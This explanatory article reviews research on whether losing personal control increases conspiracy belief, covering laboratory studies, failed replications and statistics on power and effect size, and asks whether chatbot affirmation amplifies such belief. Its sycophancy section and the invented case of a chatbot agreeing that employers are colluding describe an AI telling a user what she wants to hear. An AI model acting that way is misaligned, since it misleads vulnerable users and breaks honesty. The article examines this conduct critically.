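# Does losing personal control make people more susceptible to conspiracy beliefs that a chatbot affirms?

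## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A conspiracy theory explains an important event or circumstance as the result of a secret plot. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied why people believe such theories, and their most common answer involves control. According to compensatory control theory, people who feel unable to control their own lives look for order elsewhere, and a secret plot is at least an orderly explanation. Chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that reply in ordinary language, complicate the question because they tend to agree with their users.

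In an invented case, a warehouse worker has lost her job and is two months behind on rent. She has sent out sixty applications and heard nothing. She tells a chatbot she has begun to suspect that employers in her city are secretly colluding to keep people like her out of work. The chatbot replies that this sounds right, since companies talk to each other more than they admit. Does the reply make her more convinced, and does it affect her more than it would a neighbour with a steady job who had typed the same thing?

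### Three links

The worry about this user combines three separate claims:

1. Losing control raises conspiracy belief (the control link).
2. A chatbot's affirmation, meaning a reply that treats the theory as true or likely, raises conspiracy belief (the affirmation link).
3. Affirmation raises conspiracy belief more in people who have lost control than in people who have not (amplification).

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Losing a job might make people more likely to believe conspiracy theories they pick up from friends and websites, while a chatbot's agreement has no effect. Or agreement might persuade people equally whether or not they had lost a job, and the job loss might have no effect of its own. Amplification could hold even if affirmation had no effect on average, for example if it strengthened belief among people who had lost control and weakened it equally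 among everyone else.

People in trouble could be at greater risk even if amplification is false. Suppose affirmation adds the same amount to the worker's belief and her neighbour's. If she started out more suspicious, she still ends up more suspicious. And if people out of work spend more evenings putting such questions to a chatbot, more of them will receive the affirming reply. A developer would therefore still have reason to care about who uses the product and what they already believe.

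### Conspiracy theories and belief in them

A conspiracy theory is a claim that two or more people secretly coordinated to do something harmful that matters to the public. Douglas and Sutton (2023), in *What Are Conspiracy Theories?*, add the condition that the public does not already accept the claim. By their definition, the belief that Mossad secretly organised the 9/11 attacks is a conspiracy theory, but the belief that Al-Qaeda did so is not. They concede that the condition is fuzzy, because nobody can say how many people must accept a claim before it counts as public knowledge. Nera and Schöpfer (2023), in *What is so special about conspiracy theories?*, instead emphasise the claim that the public is being lied to so that some group can pursue a harmful and selfish agenda.

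Neither definition requires the claim to be false. Most of the conspiracy theories that psychologists study are false, and Douglas and Sutton argue that conspiracy theories as a class are prone to error, partly because a secret plot would leave less evidence than an open decision. But the laid-off warehouse worker's suspicion has a close precedent. In February 2009 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), raided the offices of Ian Kerr, whose company kept files on construction workers, many of them union members or people who had raised safety concerns. Building firms checked applicants' names against the files before hiring. The ICO's *Construction employment deny list* calls this a 30-year conspiracy. The files covered 3,213 workers and more than 40 companies subscribed, according to the law firm Hunton's *ICO Dawn Raid Uncovers Covert Database of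 Construction Workers*. A British electrician who voiced this suspicion in 2005 would have been stating a true conspiracy theory. So a chatbot needs evidence about employers in the warehouse worker's city to decide how to answer her, because the kind of claim she is making doesn't determine whether it is true.

Conspiracy belief is belief in one or more specific conspiracy theories. Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. Researchers measure both with questionnaires, asking people how far they agree with a list of statements or how likely they think each one is. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to Believe*, a review of 279 studies, distinguish several kinds of measure, of which three matter most:

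- Measures of specific theories name an event or a culprit. One item used by Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, reads: "Princess Diana's death was an assassination rather than an accident."
- General measures describe a type of plot without tying it to an event: "New and advanced technology which would harm current industry is being suppressed."
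- Mentality measures ask about the overall outlook. Bruder and colleagues' five-item questionnaire includes "I think that there are secret organizations that greatly influence political decisions," which people rate from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certain).

Researchers disagree about whether to measure the general tendency to believe conspiracy theories or belief in a specific one. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, favour the general tendency, because people recognise a specific item as a "conspiracy theory" and may hide their agreement, and because such items mean little outside one culture. Biddlestone and colleagues point out that agreeing with a mentality item doesn't commit a person to any doubtful fact. Someone can agree, out of ordinary cynicism, that politicians conceal their motives. When a chatbot endorses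 one particular claim, it is natural to measure belief in that claim first, because the worker could become certain about the employers in a single evening without changing her view of secret organisations in general.

### Control and threat

Perceived control is a person's sense that they can influence what happens in their life. Researchers often measure it with the Mastery Scale, which asks people to rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Carnegie Mellon University's *Pearlin Mastery Scale* gives the examples "I have little control over the things that happen to me" and "What happens to me in the future mostly depends on me." Researchers reverse the scoring of statements like the first, so that a high total means a strong sense of control.

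The scale measures how much control people feel they have, which may not match their circumstances. Someone can lose a job, for example, and still feel in charge of what comes next. The scale sets no time frame, so it is better suited to measuring a lasting outlook than a passing mood, although experimenters use it for both.

A control threat is a task or event that lowers perceived control. In the laboratory it is usually a writing task. Stojanov and colleagues, for example, asked one group to describe, in at least six lines, a situation over which they had no control. The worker's layoff is also a control threat, but it involves more than a loss of control. If it leads to years of unstable work and unpaid bills, she is living in precarity, or lasting economic insecurity. She also faces an existential threat in the broad sense common in this literature, a felt danger to her safety, livelihood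 or way of life. These categories overlap, since Biddlestone and colleagues count low personal control as a kind of existential threat. They class it with anxiety as an internal threat, in contrast to dangers that people perceive in the world around them.

### Sycophancy and affirmation

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the evidence warrants. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) makes "beyond what the evidence warrants" precise for factual claims by defining a model as sycophantic when the support it expresses follows the user's apparent stance, beyond any effect of new evidence the user has supplied. For example, a chatbot would be responding to evidence if it moved toward the worker's view because she pasted in a leaked email in which two hiring managers agreed to reject her, but it would be sycophantic if it moved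 the same way only because she sounded more certain.

Botas and colleagues score this by estimating how strongly each prompt and each reply supports a claim, converting both to log-odds (a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1), and measuring how far the replies move as the prompts change. A score of 20 means the replies move about a fifth as far as the prompts do. Suppose a chatbot with that score tells an undecided user there is a 50% chance that employers are colluding. It would typically express about 60% to a user who sounds 88% sure.

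A single reply affirms a user's conspiracy theory if it treats the theory as true or likely. A chatbot can do this without being sycophantic. Agreeing with the British electrician once the files had come to light would be correct, and an experimenter can instruct a chatbot to argue for a theory whatever the user thinks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) grades replies on a seven-step scale that runs from strong challenge, through clarifying questions and neutrality, to implicit validation and finally explicit validation. Affirmation covers the top two steps. A reply can validate a theory implicitly, without saying "yes", by advising the worker on how to get her name off the list, for example.

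Acknowledging her feelings is different from affirming her belief. A chatbot can tell her that sixty unanswered applications would wear anyone down without saying whether there was collusion. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) holds that warmth, politeness and appropriate empathy are not sycophancy by themselves, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues also consider it legitimate to acknowledge a user's experience. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* includes among the company's goals that the model avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress and respond with empathy to possible signs of delusion.

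*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, counts uncritical mirroring of emotion as a form of sycophancy in its own right, as when a chatbot assures a furious user that anyone would be just as angry. This category is useful for borderline replies such as "You have every right to be furious with them", which sounds like sympathy but also affirms the theory, because "them" refers to the employers the user believes are colluding.

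### Reading the numbers

One invented questionnaire can illustrate the statistics. It measures belief in employer collusion from 0 to 100, and its scores have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20 points.

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If people who have just written about being helpless average 45, a comparison group averages 40, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 5/20, or 0.25. Groups that differ by this much still overlap heavily. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the helpless group scores higher only about 57% of the time. Scientifically Sound's *Cohen's d* (2017) stresses that many individuals go against the overall pattern even when d is large.

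The correlation r describes how closely two measurements move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1. If perceived control and belief in collusion correlate at r = −0.25, people one standard deviation below average in control score, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation, or 5 points, above average in belief. Biddlestone and colleagues treat an r of 0.10 as small, 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as large. r and d are on different scales. For groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.24.

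A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. With 85 people in each group, the 5-point difference above has a 95% interval from about −1 to 11. Intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. This interval is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice the estimate. With four times as many people, it would shrink to about 2 to 8.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true difference is 5 points, a study with 85 people per group has about 37% power, so a null result would be weak evidence against an effect. Reaching the customary 80% requires about 250 people per group. Stojanov and colleagues calculated that they needed 246 people across three groups, but that was to detect a larger effect, comparable to a Cohen's d of about 0.4.

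A correlation does not show what causes what. Low control might lead people to believe in conspiracies, believing in conspiracies might make people feel powerless, or unemployment might cause both. An experiment addresses this problem by assigning people to conditions at random, so that the groups differ on average only in what the experimenter did to them. A single study can find a correlation without finding an experimental effect. In Stojanov and colleagues' first experiment, people with less perceived control held stronger conspiracy beliefs (r = −0.24), but the task that lowered control did not raise belief.

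Amplification is an interaction, meaning the size of one effect depends on another factor. Testing it takes at least four groups, because the researcher has to compare two differences. The averages below are invented.

| | Neutral reply | Affirming reply | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels in control | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Has lost control, no amplification | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Has lost control, amplification | 45 | 61 | 16 |

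The interaction is the 6-point gap between a rise of 16 and a rise of 10. The middle row shows how a group can be at greater risk without an interaction. Suppose people who score above 70 become likely to act on the belief, for example by refusing to apply for jobs. If scores follow a bell curve, affirmation puts an extra 9 in every 100 people above 70 among those who feel in control, and an extra 12 in every 100 among those who have lost control, although the average rise is the same in both groups.

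Interactions are also much harder to detect than simple effects, because an interaction is the difference between two differences, and each is estimated with error. An experiment on this scale needs about 130 people to have 80% power to detect a 10-point effect of affirmation, and about 1,400 to have the same power to detect a 6-point interaction.

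## Why losing control might lead to conspiracy belief

Compensatory control theory was first meant to explain religious belief and support for governments rather than conspiracy belief. In *God and the Government*, Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) argued that people need to see the world as orderly, and that feeling in control of their own lives is only one way to meet that need.

The theory would explain a conspiracy belief in the laid-off warehouse worker as a search for order. While she had a job, her actions had predictable results: she turned up, and her employer paid her. After sixty unanswered applications, nothing she does seems to matter, so her perceived control falls. She also loses one of her reasons for thinking that events follow any order, a point that Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) stress in a later statement of the theory. A random world is unpleasant, and she can't restore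 order through her own actions, so she looks for it outside herself. If she believes that employers are secretly colluding, her rejections have a single cause, the people behind them have a motive, and she can predict what will happen to her next application.

A person who loses control could turn to something other than conspiracy belief. In *Compensatory Control*, Kay, Whitson and colleagues (2009) describe three responses: seeing patterns in noise (which they say includes superstitions and conspiracy theories), defending the institutions that keep society in order, and believing in a God who intervenes in events. They argue that these responses can replace one another, and that they are triggered by losing control in particular, not by threats or bad experiences in general.

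Much of the early evidence concerns God and government. In two experiments, Kay and his co-authors lowered people's sense of control and found that belief in God rose. As Stojanov and colleagues point out, it rose only when the questions described God as controlling events, not as a creator. This supports the theory because it suggests people wanted order and not just the general comfort of religion. In another experiment, people who had lost control defended their social and political system more strongly. The process also seemed to work in reverse, as people exaggerated their own control when the researchers cast doubt on the usefulness of outside sources of control.

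The claim that randomness is unpleasant has been tested less. Laurin, Kay and Moscovitch (2008), in *On the belief in God*, led 47 people through a visualisation exercise designed to make them anxious, and for half of them the exercise also lowered their sense of control. Anxiety was associated with stronger belief in a controlling God only in that half. The theory predicts this pattern, but a study with about two dozen people per group is weak evidence for it.

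### Random feedback and remembered helplessness

Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, reported experiments linking a loss of control to belief in conspiracies. They proposed that people who lack actual control try to gain a sense of it by finding patterns, including patterns that are not there. Nearly all later studies followed the methods of these experiments, but most failed to reproduce such effects, including van Elk and Lodder (2018), *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*.

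The experimenters lowered people's sense of control in two main ways. In one task, people looked at pairs of symbols, such as a T inside a circle, and chose the one that fitted a group. According to Kellogg Insight's *Seeing Is Believing, Unless It Isn't* (2008), the experimenters marked half of the choices wrong regardless of what people had chosen, while a comparison group received no feedback. In the other task, which Stojanov and colleagues later borrowed, people wrote about events outside their control, such as a car accident that someone else caused, while the comparison group usually recalled having full control. One experiment instead had people read that the stock market was either volatile or stable.

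The table shows the average for each group. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference between groups at least as large as the one observed if losing control had no effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Experiment | People | Method | Outcome | Lost control | Comparison | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | Random feedback | Need for structure | 44.9 | 38.2 | 0.045 |
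| 2 | 36 | Random feedback | Images seen in 12 empty pictures | 5.2 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 41 | Recall | Superstition | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 25 | Recall of a threat | Images seen in 10 pictures of random dots | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 25 | Recall of a threat | Suspicion of a conspiracy | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 44 | Volatile market | Bad reports remembered about company B (true number: 4) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
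| 6 | 50 | Recall | Images seen in 12 empty pictures | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 50 | Recall | Suspicion of a conspiracy | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.04 |

The pictures in the second experiment looked like static. Half hid a faint object, such as a boat or Saturn, and nearly everyone found those. People who had received random feedback also reported objects in 43% of the empty pictures, against 29% in the comparison group. In the test of superstition, participants read stories and rated how far two events were connected. In one story, someone stamps their feet three times before a meeting and then gets an idea approved.

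In the stock-market experiment, participants read twice as many statements about company A as about company B, but the ratio of good news to bad was two to one for both companies. People tend to link rare things with each other, in this case bad news and company B. Participants who had read that the market was volatile made this link more than those who had read that it was stable, and only 25% of them chose to invest in company B, compared with 58% of the stable-market group.

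The researchers measured suspicion with short, ambiguous stories. In one, an employee misses a promotion after colleagues talk privately with the boss. Participants rated how closely they thought these conversations were connected to the outcome.

Fear alone might have produced these results, because remembering helplessness is also frightening. In the fourth experiment, Whitson and Galinsky therefore asked everyone to recall a threatening event and varied only whether the person had been in control of it. Raters who did not know the hypothesis found no significant difference in how much threat the two groups' accounts expressed. But the test statistic implies a gap of nearly half a standard deviation, and 25 people are too few to distinguish that from zero. A follow-up, *Lacking Control* (2011), found that people who lacked control in bad circumstances saw more illusory patterns, but people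 who lacked control in good circumstances saw fewer than those with full control. If lacking control were disturbing in itself, people should have seen more patterns in good circumstances too.

The sixth experiment tested whether reassurance would remove the effect of losing control. Participants ranked their values and wrote about helplessness, then answered questions about either their most or least important value. Those asked about their most important value saw 3.2 images in the empty pictures and scored 4.2 on suspicion, about the same as a baseline group that had recalled nothing. Whitson and Galinsky concluded that discomfort makes people search for patterns and that relieving it stops them. But they did not check whether thinking about an important value also lowers suspicion in people who have not lost control, so it might make anyone less suspicious.

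That result also depends on the choice of test. Whitson and Galinsky compared the unaffirmed group with the other two combined. When they tested whether the three groups differed at all, p was 0.09 for images and 0.13 for suspicion. The combined comparison is defensible if they chose it before seeing the data, but psychologists in 2008 rarely registered their analyses in advance.

Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small and argued that this made the results more impressive, because only large effects reach significance in small samples. But with 25 people, a difference has to exceed about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true effect is smaller, every significant result from an experiment of that size will exaggerate it. No p-value in the table is below 0.01, although experiments with 80% power would produce values that low more than half the time.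 The best result on conspiracies comes from an additional experiment with 86 people, reported in an endnote. Those who recalled helplessness were more suspicious (p = 0.002), whether the story was about themselves or somebody else.

### Stolen elections and a metro line

If lost control makes people look for hidden agents, it should affect what they believe about their enemies. Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild tested this idea in four studies in *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010). In the first, they reminded people of hazards around them. Only those who generally felt little control over their lives responded by attributing more influence to a personal enemy.

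Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* describes another of the studies, which took place during the 2008 US presidential campaign. Half of a group of Kansas undergraduates considered whether they had control over serious matters, such as catching a disease or their job prospects. The other half considered trivial ones, such as how much television they watched. All of them then said whether they thought the side opposing their preferred candidate was manipulating voting machines to steal the election. Students who had considered the serious matters believed more strongly in such plots.

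Van Prooijen and Acker (2015), in *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories*, noticed a gap in this kind of evidence. When an experimenter compares people who recall helplessness with people who recall being in control, a difference might arise because remembering helplessness raises suspicion or because remembering control lowers it. In Whitson and Galinsky's work on conspiracies, only the sixth experiment had a baseline group that recalled neither.

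Van Prooijen and Acker asked about a real event, the construction of Amsterdam's North-South metro line, which damaged the foundations of many houses. Oaklander (2015), in *Here's Why People Believe In Conspiracy Theories*, reports that 119 people took part. Those who had written about being in control believed less in wrongdoing by the city council than a neutral baseline group did. This suggests that restoring control could reduce suspicion, but the writing task may not restore control. When Stojanov and colleagues used a similar task, people who wrote about being in complete control scored no higher on perceived control than people who wrote about last night's dinner.

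In a second study, van Prooijen and Acker used a survey of Americans from the last months of 1999, when many people feared that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. People who feared the "millennium bug" more were also more likely to believe in conspiracies about Kennedy's assassination and UFOs. A writing task can't easily create a threat that feels as real, but the result is a correlation. General anxiety or distrust might have led people both to fear the bug and to suspect the government.

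Stojanov and colleagues calculate that if the true effect is about average for psychology, one of Whitson and Galinsky's experiments had only 17% power to detect it, Sullivan and colleagues' had 18% and van Prooijen and Acker's had 22%. Three such experiments would all succeed less than 1% of the time. So either the true effect is much larger than average, or researchers published a favourable selection of what they tried.

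### Is a plot any comfort?

Even if the experiments had no flaws, it would be odd for a frightened person to find relief in believing that powerful people are plotting against her. The warehouse worker could see God or the government as a protector, but colluding employers would be her adversaries. Stojanov and colleagues add that a conspiracy theory usually implies that trusted institutions are lying, so believing it would undermine other sources of order she relies on. People she knows may also respect her less for believing it.

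Defenders of the theory reply that people find a known enemy easier to bear than chance. Skeptophilia's *Order out of chaos* (2015) quotes Whitson, Galinsky and Kay, who concede that vast conspiracies do not look comforting but cite evidence that people with reduced control prefer a structured, pessimistic outlook on a disease to a less structured one. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (Landau, Kay and Whitson, 2015) pooled 55 studies and found that reducing control increased people's preference for simple, clear and consistent interpretations (r = 0.25, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.5). That analysis covers many kinds of structure, though, and people who want a clearer world may not want to believe that conspirators run it.

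In a chapter of van Prooijen and van Lange's *Power, Politics, and Paranoia* (2014), Sullivan and his co-authors draw on the anthropologist Ernest Becker to explain why enemies in particular appeal to people. Danger can come from anywhere at any time, and nobody can watch for all of it, but a person who traces it to one enemy can at least watch that enemy. The warehouse worker can't do anything about bad luck, but if employers are sharing a list, she can look for it, complain to a regulator or apply in another city.

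They tested directly whether this works in their 2010 paper. When people's control was under threat, thinking about an enemy of uncertain power lowered their sense of risk from the outside world and raised their sense of personal control. But in other experiments, reviewed in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017), reading conspiracy theories immediately reduced people's sense of autonomy and control. It also made them less inclined to vote or to commit themselves to their employers. Douglas and her colleagues suggest that people may turn to conspiracy theories for relief and not get it.

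These findings may be compatible because the participants were in different situations. Sullivan and colleagues threatened people's control first, whereas Douglas and her co-authors review studies whose participants were mostly students or survey panellists who were not especially disadvantaged. A conspiracy theory gives a secure person a new enemy, but it may replace many dangers with one for someone already overwhelmed by bad luck. Douglas and her co-authors make a similar point and call for studies of people who really are disadvantaged or under threat.

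It is also unclear what would count as relief. If people want order above all, the worker could find her world more predictable and still feel powerless in it, and a questionnaire about personal control would miss the benefit. This makes the theory harder to test. Stojanov and colleagues ask which correlation would support it, since believers might be expected to feel *more* in control than other people if conspiracy beliefs restored control. Studies usually find that believers feel less in control, which fits the idea that people turn to conspiracy beliefs because they lack control, but fits equally well with those beliefs failing to restore it.

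Another objection is that people can find order more easily in religion, government, science or the belief that hard work pays off, none of which carries the stigma of a conspiracy theory. Some psychologists suspect that merely answering questions about control restores it, which would spoil an experiment that included such questions. Stojanov and colleagues, whose own method is open to this criticism, reply that if so, restoring control is so easy that nobody should need an extreme belief to do it.

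A defender can answer that people turn to conspiracy theories as a last resort, when they have lost faith in the alternatives. Sullivan and colleagues have some evidence for this. They gave students an essay that described the US government as either coping well with recession and crime or failing at both, then asked who or what was most likely to have caused various events. Students who read about the failing government were more likely to blame a personal enemy for bad events. Sullivan told Pacific Standard that people who saw the social system as orderly tended to respond to a loss of control by putting more faith in the government.

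The last-resort account predicts that losing control will lead to conspiracy belief mainly among people who distrust institutions. Without a condition like this, the theory could fit almost any result, since both rising trust in government and rising suspicion of it would count as a search for order. Van Prooijen starts from the same paradox in *An Existential Threat Model of Conspiracy Theories* and tries to specify when threat leads to suspicion. If the warehouse worker still trusts the employment office, the theory gives less reason to expect her to suspect a plot.

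### Suspicion, corruption and conspiracy

The early experiments may not have measured conspiracy belief. Seeing a boat in static, for example, is not a conspiracy belief. Stojanov and colleagues accept that pattern perception is related to conspiracy belief but deny that one reduces to the other. They give the example of the "umbrella man", who opened an umbrella as John F. Kennedy's car approached. Someone who connects the umbrella with the assassination has noticed a pattern, but to have a conspiracy theory they would also need a story, such as a Soviet plot to kill the president for political ends.

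Whitson and Galinsky's promotion story is closer to a test of conspiracy belief than their images of static, because it involves people who might have coordinated. But a participant could think the conversations affected the promotion without thinking anyone had plotted. For example, a colleague might have given the boss an honest opinion. A missed promotion at one firm also hardly matters to the public, so even a belief that colleagues had plotted would fall outside the usual definition of a conspiracy theory.

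Stojanov and colleagues raise a different difficulty with the metro-line questions, which they regard as questions about corruption. Van Prooijen and Acker asked, for example, whether council members had taken money from construction companies and whether the council had moved part of the budget into other people's bank accounts. Stojanov and colleagues cite evidence that belief in corruption and belief in conspiracy theories are distinct. These accusations are still conspiracy theories, even though such things happen, because officials who secretly take bribes are coordinating to do something harmful that matters to the public. The objection is stronger against generalising from the result, because someone who suspects a city council of taking bribes over a botched building project may only be drawing on what they know about city councils, and need not be any readier to believe that the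 moon landings were faked.

Sullivan and colleagues' question about voting machines comes closest to a standard measure because it concerns a specific secret plot of obvious public importance. But the accused were rivals of the participants' own candidate during an election, so the answers show how losing control affects people's suspicion of those they already oppose.

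## What happened when the laboratory experiments were repeated

Most researchers who repeated these experiments with more people found no effect. When psychologists pool the experiments on control and conspiracy belief, the average effect is close to zero. Defenders of the theory can reply that writing about a bad memory is a weak substitute for losing control of one's life. Researchers have tested parts of this reply, but they can't randomly assign people to serious losses of control, such as losing a job.

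### How many people an experiment needs

The early experiments mostly compared groups of between 10 and 45 people. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the effect. In standard deviations, the difference between the averages of two groups of n people has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about √(2/n). Psychologists call a difference significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an experiment to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

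n = 2 × (2.8/d)²

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting an effect of 0.5 requires 63 people per group, an effect of 0.2 requires 392, and an effect of 0.1 requires nearly 1,600.

Stojanov and colleagues assumed a true effect of 0.2 when they calculated that the early experiments had low power. Under the same assumption, five of their own six studies had a 30% chance or less of detecting a difference between people who had lost control and a neutral group. A null result from any one of them is weak evidence, so the studies are most useful when combined.

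### New experiments on conspiracy belief

Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, reported seven experiments. Three measured magical thinking, one conspiracy beliefs, one paranormal beliefs, and two the tendency to detect other beings at work. Overall, threatening people's sense of control had no effect on any of these.

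When a conventional test finds no significant effect, there may be no effect or too little data to detect one. Van Elk and Lodder therefore also used Bayesian analysis, which compares how probable the results would be with and without an effect. The comparison favoured no effect. But only one of their experiments concerned conspiracy beliefs, so their results are mainly evidence against the broader claim that people who lose control see patterns that aren't there.

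Stojanov and colleagues focused on conspiracy belief. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The table compares people who had recalled a lack of control with a neutral group. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations. A positive number means the first group held stronger conspiracy beliefs, as the theory predicts.

| Study | People analysed | Measure of belief | Lost control | Neutral | Difference |
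|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | General tendency (1–7) | 3.66 | 3.99 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 271 | General tendency (1–7) | 3.96 | 3.77 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 195 | General tendency (1–7) | 3.33 | 3.19 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 192 | 15 specific theories (1–9) | 3.27 | 3.31 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 281 | 14 specific theories (1–7) | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.00 |
| 6, competent government | 259 | General tendency (1–7) | 3.98 | 4.15 | −0.14 |
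| 6, incompetent government | 242 | General tendency (1–7) | 4.16 | 4.08 | +0.06 |

The totals for the first, second and fifth studies include a third group, who wrote about being in control. None of the differences is significant, and the largest is in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts.

The fifth study tested whether people who lose control are drawn only to theories in which somebody is in charge, as they were in Kay's experiment on God. Stojanov and colleagues collected 112 conspiracy theories from other participants and made seven pairs. Raters had found the theories in each pair about equally believable and equally typical of conspiracy theories, but only one of the two involved a plan to control people or events. In one pair, the first theory was that Russia started America's hippie movement to weaken the country's values, and the second was that Russia sent people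 into space before Yuri Gagarin and they died there. Losing control did not raise belief in either kind of theory.

This was a hard test of the theory, though, because participants rejected nearly all of these claims. Their average rating was about 2 on a scale where 1 meant "strongly disagree". Feeling helpless may not be enough to make someone believe a claim they find absurd. The warehouse worker's suspicion about employers is much more plausible, and a loss of control might affect it more.

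The sixth study tested the idea that people turn to conspiracy theories as a last resort, when they can't rely on the government. Half the participants read about the American government's response to Hurricane Irma in 2017, which the passage described as timely and well managed. The others read about the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, including the deaths of people left without water or protection. If the last-resort idea is right, losing control should raise conspiracy belief more among those who read about Katrina.

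The averages lean in the direction the last-resort idea predicts. Among people who read about Katrina, those who had lost control scored 0.08 points higher than the neutral group, and among people who read about Irma, they scored 0.17 points lower. The gap between these two differences is about a fifth of a standard deviation, but with 501 people its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.55. The study therefore gives the last-resort idea no real support, but does not rule out a substantial effect. Stojanov and colleagues also did not measure whether the passages changed anyone's trust in the government.

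Pooling the studies gave an effect size (d) of −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.13. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 20 points, that interval runs from 4 points less belief to about 3 points more. It excludes an effect of 0.2 in the predicted direction but not one of 0.1. The researchers left out the second study because its writing task had not lowered perceived control relative to the neutral group. Including it would have moved the estimate closer to zero.

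They also calculated the probability that control had no effect, starting from even odds. It was 60% for the first study and at least 90% for each of the others. These figures depend on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts. If it predicts a large one, a small real effect can produce data that look like evidence of no effect.

### Egypt and Saudi Arabia

The largest single test was conducted in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, whereas most of this research uses American and European samples. In *Conspiracy and Misperception Belief in the Middle East and North Africa*, Nyhan and Zeitzoff (2018) surveyed 1,007 Egyptians and 1,008 Saudis in the spring of 2016, having registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. One group listed several experiences in which they had little control, and another listed experiences in which they had complete control. Both groups then wrote a short essay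 about the most extreme experience on their list. A third group served as a baseline. All participants then rated the accuracy of six false or unsupported claims on a four-point scale.

The participants were familiar with these claims, and many believed them. For example, 67% considered it somewhat or very accurate that the United States was secretly helping Islamic State take power in Syria and Iraq. Hardly anyone took the theories seriously in the fifth online study, but that problem does not arise here.

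Recalling a lack of control had no detectable effect on conspiracy belief. People who had done so scored 0.01 points lower than the baseline group and 0.02 points higher than people who had recalled being in control. Based on the standard errors, the task is unlikely to have raised belief by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation above the baseline. Stojanov and colleagues estimated that the study had an 88% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 if one existed, so its null result is much stronger evidence than one from a small experiment.

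Nyhan and Zeitzoff also looked for a larger effect among people who disliked the West or disliked Jews and Israel, but found no evidence of one. Such an effect would be expected if losing control leads people to blame their enemies, as the American experiment on stolen elections suggested.

People who had recalled being in control reported more control than either of the other groups, so the writing tasks did change how people felt. But the tasks may mainly have raised control in that group rather than lowered it among people who had recalled lacking control, which weakens the result a little. The comparison between these two groups, which Nyhan and Zeitzoff had registered, is therefore more informative than the comparison with the baseline. Their participants were also disproportionately young, male and educated, and the researchers acknowledge that people who feel less control over their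 lives might respond differently.

Hart and Graether (2018), in *Something's Going on Here*, also found no effect of control, according to Stojanov and colleagues. The study used a general questionnaire, with items on topics such as secret experiments on the public. Stojanov and colleagues estimated that it had only a 52% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2.

In the first study of a thesis by Thresher-Andrews (2020), participants who felt a lack of control believed more strongly in conspiracy theories. Isolated positive results like this are to be expected even if control has no effect, because about one experiment in forty would still produce a significant difference in the predicted direction by chance.

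### The experiment on God

In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019), Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues repeated the experiment in which people who had lost control came to believe more strongly in a controlling God. Kay, who led the original work, was a co-author. The original result was based on about nine people per group, and Hoogeveen and colleagues estimated its statistical power at 12% to 17%. They recruited 829 people, 438 in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States, and agreed the hypotheses and analyses with the reviewers before collecting data.

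Participants recalled something positive from the past few months that they had either controlled completely or not controlled at all. They then rated how much God or some other nonhuman entity controls events, on a seven-point scale. In the United States, the average rating was 3.37 among those who recalled a lack of control and 3.20 among those who recalled having control. In the Netherlands, the averages were 2.55 and 2.76, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

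Hoogeveen and colleagues summarised the evidence with Bayes factors, which are ratios of how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The American data were about 11 times as probable if the task had no effect as if it raised belief, and the same ratio for the Dutch data was about 5.

However, the task had not changed people's sense of control. Participants had understood the instructions, since Americans who recalled an uncontrollable event rated their control over it at 2.3 out of 7, compared with 5.9 in the other group. But when asked how much control they had over their lives, the two groups differed by only 0.08 standard deviations in the United States and 0.01 in the Netherlands.

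Kay and his co-authors expected belief in God to restore the control that the task removed, so participants may already have recovered by the time they answer questions about control. But that would explain such a result only if belief in God had risen. It had not, so any loss of control should still have been visible.

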